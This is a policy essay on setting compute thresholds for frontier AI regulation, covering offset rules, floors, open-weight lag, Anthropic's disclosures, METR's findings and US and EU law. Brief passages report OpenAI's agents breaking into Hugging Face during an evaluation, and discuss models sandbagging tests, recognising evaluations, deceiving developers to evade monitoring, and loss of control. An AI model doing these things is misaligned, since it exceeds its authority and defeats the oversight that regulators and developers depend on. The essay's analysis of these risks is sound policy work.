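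Pilz and colleagues conclude only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The leaders' advantage shrinks if useful performance has a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and later improvements hardly mattered. It also shrinks if leading developers slow down to work on safety. Under the offset rule, however, a slower frontier would also make the threshold rise more slowly. If the record only doubled each year, the threshold would cover Elm's abilities for 11 months instead of 8.

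### How much time defenders get

The critical period ends once people outside the leading companies can use the ability freely. A rough measure of its length is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take to match the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers. When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

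Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and longer exercises in which they attacked a simulated company network. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In the long exercises, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

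The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests some open models do better on well-known tests than in real use. For example, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored 84.5% on a hacking benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it 6 to 7 months behind on a wider set of hacking tests in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

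Six months is therefore a fair estimate of the warning that regulators and defenders get. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but its customers also have to install the fix, and attackers can use a public fix to locate the flaw in the meantime. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox browser security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases.

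People who run computer networks disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop many others, but Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both are probably right about different targets, since a six-month head start is worth a lot to a technology company with a security team and much less to an organisation that updates its computers once a year.

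On the assumed figures, the offset rule should still cover an open-weight model that matched Elm after six months, because training it would take about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold. Actual open models have used much less compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147.4. Given the wide margins of error on both scores, the two models were level. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. The offset threshold, at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, was more than eight times the amount Kimi K2.5 used, so it would not have covered the model.

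Ordinary progress can't explain most of that difference. Efficiency gains of 6 times a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.7 over that period. Grok 4's training may have used compute inefficiently, and Epoch's figure for that compute is speculative. Distillation from larger models may also have helped Moonshot, and benchmarks may miss abilities that depend on size. The eight-month estimate assumes that the record-holder gets as much from its compute as anyone could at the time. When it doesn't, other models can match its abilities with compute below the threshold sooner than estimated, or even from the start.

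The fixed thresholds didn't cover Kimi K2.5 either, since it was below the European one as well as the American ones. Seven other open-weight models from the previous eight months, including DeepSeek's and one from OpenAI, were trained with between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimates. None of these models had ever been large enough for the laws to cover, so a rising threshold didn't remove any of them from coverage.

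### Dangers that better defences don't offset

Kumar and Manning ask whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its closeness to the frontier. The answer depends on the danger. Hacking is mostly a contest between attackers and defenders, so the risk from an attacker's model depends largely on how it compares with the models defenders have. That risk tends to fall as the frontier advances, if defenders can use their lead.

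For biological weapons, by contrast, Pilz and colleagues argue that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. A defender would also have to test a treatment, manufacture it and get it to patients, and a better model would not make those steps instant. The risk therefore depends on what the model can do, regardless of what other models can do, and it may grow as more people gain access. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

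Some dangerous biological tools may never use nearly as much training compute as the largest models. Pilz and colleagues cite an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, because similar tools might help someone design a weapon. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A threshold based on general-purpose models would not cover such a tool, whether the threshold was fixed or moving.

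Loss of control over an AI system is another danger that a better model might not offset. If the best models are themselves hard to control, using them to guard against weaker ones adds a risk. If a leading developer recognises that a model is hard to control and shelves it, efficiency gains will still let a less careful developer build an equivalent later, and under the offset rule that developer might have no duty to test it.

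California's law defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. These numbers don't change when someone trains a larger model. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from another source, but only if that source isn't a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't argue that its model's help with a weapon was harmless because a rival's model already gave the same help.

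The law's scope is narrower than that definition. The legislature said it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But it also found that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, so it was choosing which group to deal with first rather than declaring the rest safe.

The law also requires California's Department of Technology, from January 2027, to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. If training runs keep growing, this requirement favours a higher threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. Under an offset rule, each new record for training compute would automatically make some compulsory reports voluntary.

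### Adding a floor

An obvious repair is to combine the two kinds of threshold. The law would cover a model if it reached either the moving threshold or a fixed number L, called a floor. A model needs to reach only the lower of the two, so the combined threshold is:

T(t) = min(F(t)/k, L)

While the moving threshold is below the floor, the rule is an ordinary offset rule. Once the moving threshold rises past the floor, every model above it is also above the floor, so it no longer affects which models are covered. The law is then a fixed threshold again, so setting a floor amounts to deciding where the moving threshold should stop.

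The growing workload then returns. The number of new covered models a year, about ln(k)/s under the offset rule, stays steady only while k does. Above a floor, the distance from the record keeps increasing, and the number becomes:

N(t) ≈ ln(F(t)/L)/s

If the record grows 4.5 times a year and the largest-model share s is 0.16, the number of new models above a fixed floor each year, N, rises by ln(4.5)/0.16, or about nine, every year. With a floor set at a tenth of the initial record, the regulator would face 14 new models in the first year, 24 in the second, 33 in the third and 43 in the fourth. Kumar and Manning forecast almost the same rise. Their median number of new models above 10^26 FLOP grows by an average of nine a year from 2025 to 2028, and their median number above 10^25 grows by a little less.

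The next table compares three floors. The second column starts from Elm's record and uses the assumed growth and efficiency gains. The third comes from Kumar and Manning's median forecast, which has its own assumptions about growth.

| Floor (FLOP) | Months that Elm's abilities stay covered | New models covered in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 |
| 10^27 | 8 | 17 |
| 10^26 | 15 | 34 |
| 10^25 | 31 | 48 |

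A floor of 10^27 FLOP would add almost no models to coverage, but it wouldn't help with Elm's abilities, which drop out before the moving threshold reaches that level. A floor of 10^26 would keep them covered for seven more months and more than double the number of new models covered in 2028. The European threshold of 10^25, used as a floor, would cover three times as many models and delay the loss of coverage to two and a half years. Keeping the abilities covered for three years would take a floor of about 4.6 × 10^24, which happens to be in the middle of the range that the open-weight models used.

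A low floor would catch many more models, most of them harmless. By the end of 2023, Epoch's list already had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, compared with 4 above 10^25, and it leaves out many small models. But a floor of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, based on the training compute reported by IT之家.

The burden a floor creates depends on the duties attached to it. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments facing a growing list of models could lighten the requirements for the less risky ones while hiring more staff. For example, a floor might require only a short test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and a report of any serious incident. Only models above the moving threshold would need audits and full safety reports. The regulator would still receive more reports each year, but each would take less time to read.

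The regulator could also wait to set the floor until there was evidence of danger, which would combine the offset rule with *Transformer*'s idea. The threshold would rise with the record as long as tests of the largest models showed nothing alarming. If tests showed that Elm could help to make a virus, the regulator would fix a floor well below Elm's training compute, such as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Its workload would grow only after it had found a reason to do more. But developers would have to run the tests early and report them honestly, and the regulator would have to act within months. A floor of 10^26 FLOP set a year after Elm's release would cover models with Elm's abilities for only about three more months.

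## When the largest training run is not the most capable model

Under both the leader rule and the offset rule, a regulator focuses on the models nearest the compute record, on the assumption that they are also the most capable. Elm, the hypothetical record-holder at 10^27 FLOP, has fitted that assumption in every example so far, but real models from 2025 and 2026 fit it much less well.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

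On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, and considerably less for many of them. He added that public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high. According to comments by backslashN in the thread, Sam McCandlish said that some of the models below 10^26 pushed the frontier of capabilities and that the figures include reinforcement learning. The figures therefore don't omit a large amount of compute spent on that later stage of training.

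According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

If Elm's training run is the largest, the offset threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American laws, and it excludes all of these models. A regulator could widen the offset to include them. The next table shows the factor needed for models of different sizes, and how many new models the regulator would then have to supervise each year if the largest one uses 16% of that year's training compute.

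| Smallest model the regulator wants to cover (FLOP) | Factor needed | New models covered a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50 | 24 |
| 10^25 | 100 | 29 |

The extra work looks manageable, but the wider offset would help only for a while. With a factor of 50, the threshold starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reaches 9 × 10^25 a year later if the largest training run grows 4.5-fold. A company that keeps its runs about the same size and improves its models mainly through better methods would soon fall below the threshold again, even as its models became more capable.

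"Most" allows exceptions, which may include the most important models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the models below that level are more likely to be Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If his illustrative figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 is right, an offset of ten from Elm would cover it. Anthropic would then still have to keep a safety framework and would escape only the duties attached to each smaller model. That is a real gap, since some of those smaller models advanced the frontier when they came out, but it is narrower than one would infer from the headline number.

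backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion about international agreements. Some proposals would let developers share new methods openly, because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller and less visible cluster is enough. Nesov replies that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. He guesses that methods developed in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, in which case matching Fable 5 would still take around 10^26 FLOP.

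### Larger models that score lower

Kaplan also compared models' pre-training loss with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pre-training but scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

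The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, often cited as proof that compute no longer tracks capability, is a comparison of losses, and the compute figures are less clear. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 suggest that OpenAI built them on similar base models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25, so o3 used less than GPT-4.5 unless its later training took more than about 2.6 × 10^25. For o1, that later training probably took less than 10% of the base model's compute, or under 3.8 × 10^24. If OpenAI then increased it tenfold for o3, the total could be above or below GPT-4.5's. A threshold that counts only pre-training would almost certainly rank GPT-4.5 above the more capable o3. Counting every stage of training might avoid that error, which is a good argument for doing so.

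The change is industry-wide. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Its list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, which OpenAI sold as the small, cheap version of o1. An offset rule is likely to fail to cover such a model when it is released.

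### Why the link has weakened

Reinforcement learning is the main reason the largest training run may not produce the most capable model. Developers use it to teach reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. The method was new enough in 2024 that a small amount of compute produced a large improvement, so models trained with similar total compute could differ widely in ability.

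This part of the problem may correct itself. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than a year, because tripling it would soon mean nearly tripling the whole budget. After that, better models would again need larger runs. OpenAI's charts for o1 also support this. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor, but the gain was only half as large for reinforcement learning as for computing spent on each answer. Where 100 times as much computing per answer takes a model from about 20% to 80%, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much, an increase that would show up in a count of training compute.

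Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that the correction had not gone far by the end of 2026. Most of the company's models were still below 10^26 FLOP, even with reinforcement learning included.

Compute used at run time is harder to cover with a training threshold, because none of it is used during training. A user can pay for a longer chain of reasoning, or have the model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A model below the threshold that uses 100 times as much compute on each answer may outperform a model above it that answers immediately. The regulator classifies the model once, but the model's abilities in use depend partly on the customer's budget. Cost does limit misuse that relies on run-time compute, since someone has to pay for every answer, whereas better training improves the model for every user.

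Distillation lets a company that is behind gain abilities without paying to discover them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers also copy efficiency gains that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training exercises at lower prices. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

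Following the leader therefore saves them about seven months. At the assumed rates, the compute record grows by a factor of 4.5 each year and efficiency by a factor of six, so the leader's training improves as if its compute had grown 27-fold each year, or about sevenfold in seven months. A follower that saved this full factor of seven could match Elm with roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The offset threshold would cover that model if it appeared immediately, but not if it appeared seven months later, when the threshold would have risen to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This calculation probably overstates the separate effect of following, because some of the copied methods are already counted in the general efficiency gain.

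### METR's findings inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about what now drives progress. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

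According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the speed-up as of October to Anthropic's own use of AI in research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This is compatible with training compute still mattering, because METR was explaining why progress had become faster, and steady growth in compute can contribute to progress without speeding it up. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger runs. If that contribution continued unchanged while the total rate rose to 1.9 times its old level, larger runs would account for about 26% of progress. They would still help as much as before, but a regulator who judged the pace of AI by the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

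Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should. It also lists reasons why the estimated doubling could be too high. The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for the comparison, may have been unusually slow.

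There is another reading in which compute matters a good deal, though not the compute that a threshold measures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

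If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

Experiments mostly don't count towards any one model's training compute, so neither the leader rule nor the offset rule would cover them. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If Tadepalli is right, a regulator interested in the speed of progress should watch the other nine-tenths. He says his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

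According to METR's report, the systems that did most to speed up Anthropic's work were unreleased. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Staff with access to the best of them reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are a poor measure of output, but they suggest that the models with the greatest effect on AI development may be ones the public has never used. A rule that covers models only on release would miss them, however accurately it measured compute.

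### The Hugging Face break-in and California's law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Whether California's SB 53 requires a developer to report such an event depends on both the law's compute threshold and its definition of an incident. The definition is probably the greater obstacle to requiring a report.

The compute definition requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its recent models, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents ran on one that qualifies. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's disclosure shows that a model can be at the frontier of capabilities and still be below the compute threshold.

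A critical safety incident is any of four events. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

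Nobody appears to have died or been injured because of the break-in, and the known damage was far less than $1 billion. Only the law's deception provision could plausibly apply, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and what the evaluation was designed to provoke. Even if the model had used ten times the required compute, OpenAI might well have had no legal duty to report the model's actions.

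Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have been enough to make this event reportable. A legislature that wants to hear about such events would also have to include them in its definition of a reportable incident, for example by listing any case in which a developer's model enters someone else's computers without permission. It could apply the reporting duty to all of a large developer's models. The usual reason for exempting smaller models is the burden of compliance, which is a weak reason here because reporting incidents requires little work when there are none.

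### The dispute over a line at 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic favours covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the current American threshold. An obvious reason is that, by Kaplan's figures, the 10^26 threshold leaves most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside the duties that apply to individual models, including some that were among the best available. A 10^25 threshold would cover those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

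David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that such a low threshold would burden small firms. The factor of 100 is correct for a model of Elm's size. It is 50 for Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, and would be 30 for Fable 5 by Nesov's figure, but it is less than ten for the Claude models that Kaplan described. Sacks is comparing the threshold with the largest runs, and the disclosure was a warning that some of the strongest models are much smaller.

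His point about small firms would be a strong argument against a threshold based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, which many start-ups could raise, and Epoch had counted 12 developers above that level by mid-2025. But Anthropic's position concerns large developers. If "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, as it now does in the American laws, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no new duties.

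Without the revenue condition, the compute threshold must be high enough to exempt small companies, which puts it above many capable models. Adding the condition allows a much lower threshold, because the threshold then only has to exclude big companies' trivial models, such as a small speech recogniser. The remaining drawback is that large developers have to write reports on more of their models. An offset of 100 below Elm, which gives the same 10^25 FLOP, would cover about 29 new models a year before the revenue condition removed any, compared with 14 for an offset of ten.

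Under a revenue test, a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model larger than Elm and still count as small. A test based on spending would cover that laboratory.

### What a regulator could measure instead

Compute became the usual measure partly because regulators can know it in advance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how much this depended on pre-training being the main source of progress. Larger runs needed scarce chips and energy, so governments could see which companies were preparing them, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of how capable the resulting model would be. Any replacement has to give regulators at least some of this information before training starts.

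Capability tests measure what a regulator cares about, but no one can test a model before it exists. The regulator can, however, use the results of the developer's previous models. A capability version of the offset rule could cover any model that scores within, say, ten points of the best score on an index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, ten points is a lag of about eight and a half months. Among the four OpenAI models, with o3 as the leader, the rule would cover o1 but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. A developer with a covered model would then have to give notice of its next large run, whatever the size.

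Such a rule would have trouble with models near the line. Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini is five points wide, half the offset. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which Kaplan mentions as a complication for Anthropic's own evaluations. Tying the rule to a single index would reward companies for hiding the abilities that the index measures. Testers would have to keep some questions secret and change them often.

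Revenue and spending are known before training, and a company can't easily disguise them from auditors. They show which developers have the means to build dangerous models, but not which of their models are dangerous. Research and development spending is a better guide than revenue because it includes the experiments that Tadepalli considers so important and doesn't depend on having customers. But it would be a poor way to find a small company that had copied a large one's methods.

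Pre-training loss comes closest to keeping the advantages of compute while accounting for better methods. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thinks it is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI's published figures support this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to those figures and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says that the first model to start producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

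A developer can forecast loss, too, by training a few small models with the planned method, drawing the curve and extending it to the full run. But the regulator would have to trust the developer's curve, whereas it can check a compute figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. The forecast would also not cover the gains from reinforcement learning, which for a long time made up most of OpenAI's gains. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later.

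Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Models break text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token, and each company tests on its own data. OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because the model uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set. Measuring the loss per byte of text would solve the token problem, but a regulator would still need a shared test set that no company had trained on. A company that trained on similar text could lower its loss without making the model better at anything else.

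Kaplan also objects to any limit on pre-training because larger models may be safer, and this objection applies to compute thresholds too. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models misbehaved less. IT之家 reports misalignment scores, where lower is better, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size itself reduces misbehaviour, rules that push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning could increase it. The evidence is thin, because better models are also better at noticing tests and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in large models. However, duties such as audits and reports would push developers towards smaller models much less than a limit on training would.

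| Measure | What a regulator can know before training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | the planned size of the run | better methods, distillation, computing at run time |
| Capability tests | how well the developer's earlier models did | the new model, until at least part of its training is done |
| Revenue | whether the company is large | rich companies with few sales, differences between models |
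| Research spending | how much the company can invest in better models | small companies that copy others' methods |
| Pre-training loss | the developer's own forecast | gains from reinforcement learning and at run time |

Kaplan would combine capability scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Nearly all of these measures depend on access to a company that the regulator has already identified. The regulator can use compute, revenue or research spending to identify companies, and a developer's total research spending may be more informative for this purpose than the size of its largest run.

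## Writing a self-adjusting threshold into law

Whatever a legal threshold measures, its number has to change when it goes out of date. A legislature can amend the number each time, let an agency choose new ones, or write a formula into the law that updates it automatically. The offset rule needs a formula. The closest thing to one in American AI regulation was an export rule from January 2025, which ended before any company had to comply with it.

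### Legislature, agency or formula

Legislation is the slowest method. California's SB 53 took nearly nine months from introduction to signature, according to AGORA's dates. At the assumed growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the record would roughly triple in that time. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a statute takes more effort than an agency's rule but has more democratic legitimacy, and that several legal arguments that can defeat a rule don't work against a statute.

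An agency can act faster than a legislature and usually knows more about the subject, but it has only the powers the legislature gives it. A company can challenge a decision in court by arguing that the agency lacked the power, followed the wrong procedure or gave poor reasons. American courts have become stricter about agency powers. They stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and under the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear authority for decisions of great economic or political importance. If the law expressly lets the agency change the threshold, the agency can answer most of these objections.

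A formula can adjust the threshold as often as its update schedule allows. Its weakness is accountability, because nobody decides on any particular change. If a dangerous model drops out of coverage, the agency can say that it only applied the formula.

| | New legislation | Agency decision | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | often a year or more | months to a few years | every scheduled update |
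| Who answers for a change | elected legislators | the head of the agency | the legislators who wrote the formula |
| When companies lobby | at every amendment | at every review | at the drafting, then over what counts as a run |
| What a court can review | mainly whether the law is constitutional | authority, procedure, reasons and evidence | constitutionality, and whether the agency measured and calculated correctly |

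SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is an example of how lobbying can reverse the purpose of an updating clause. The version that the state Senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test was meant to keep the bill from covering too few models as methods improved, since it would have applied to smaller and smaller training runs. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million on top of the compute threshold, to keep the bill from covering too many models.

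### Powers that already exist

The European Commission has the broadest power. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it raise or lower the compute threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under authority from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. Article 97 requires it to consult national experts first. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The threshold is still the original 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't appear to have used this power.

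The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Neither the leader rule nor the offset rule has a similar provision for small but very capable models.

The Commission probably could not adopt the offset rule by delegated act, because a single act that made all future changes automatic would deprive Parliament and the Council of their chance to object to each one. It could instead calculate a tenth of the largest run's compute every year and propose that number.

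California's SB 53 does not let any agency change the threshold. The Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's purposes.

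The offset rule fits the department's main task of keeping the definition of a frontier model matched to the models at the frontier. It does less well on the other criteria. A developer can know its status early only if the law fixes that status when training starts, and outsiders can't verify a threshold that depends on a rival's confidential figures.

The final version of **SB 1047** would have set the compute threshold at 10^26 until January 1, 2027, when California's Government Operations Agency was to set a new one. If the agency missed that date, the old threshold would have applied until it acted. The agency couldn't change the law's other threshold, a minimum training cost of $100 million, so models that cost less would have stayed exempt however far it lowered the compute threshold.

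**The FRONTIER Act** is a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, after public notice and comment. The Under Secretary could also raise the revenue and spending amounts that decide which developers have the heavier duties. The aim is to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must weigh algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation.

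*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary can't lower the threshold. This fits poorly with the criteria, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The offset rule can't lower the threshold either, but it at least raises the threshold only when somebody trains a larger model.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the Under Secretary waited two years between reviews and the increase took effect 180 days later, the compute used in the largest training run would grow more than 40-fold over that period. The Under Secretary could act sooner, but probably couldn't adopt the offset rule under this power. The bill ties the threshold to catastrophic risk, and a company could argue in court that distance from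 the largest run is a different test.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this provision as aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text had not been released by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

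A competing bill already contains a threshold that moves by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems. The bill covers a system if it cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud-computing prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, the training threshold in FLOP rises by a factor of about 1.4 each year. The ratio of the largest training run to the threshold would still roughly triple each year. But cloud prices are easy to look up, so developers could work out the threshold without knowing a competitor's secrets.

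### The exemption in the AI Diffusion Framework

The closest legal precedent for the two compute rules is an exemption in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its rule required a licence to send an AI model's weights abroad if the developer had trained the model with 10^26 operations or more and had not published the weights. For most destinations outside a list of 18 close partners, officials would refuse the licence by default.

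The rule did not control open-weight models. BIS judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. If anyone could download a powerful open model in the future, however, a foreign government would have no reason to steal a weaker closed one, and requiring a licence for the closed model would burden its developer without any benefit. BIS therefore exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

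The binding text defined "less powerful" by compute. It exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. That number was not to fall as algorithms improved. The threshold for a licence was therefore:

T(t) = max(10^26, P(t))

Here P(t) is the highest value so far of the number of operations needed to match the best open model.

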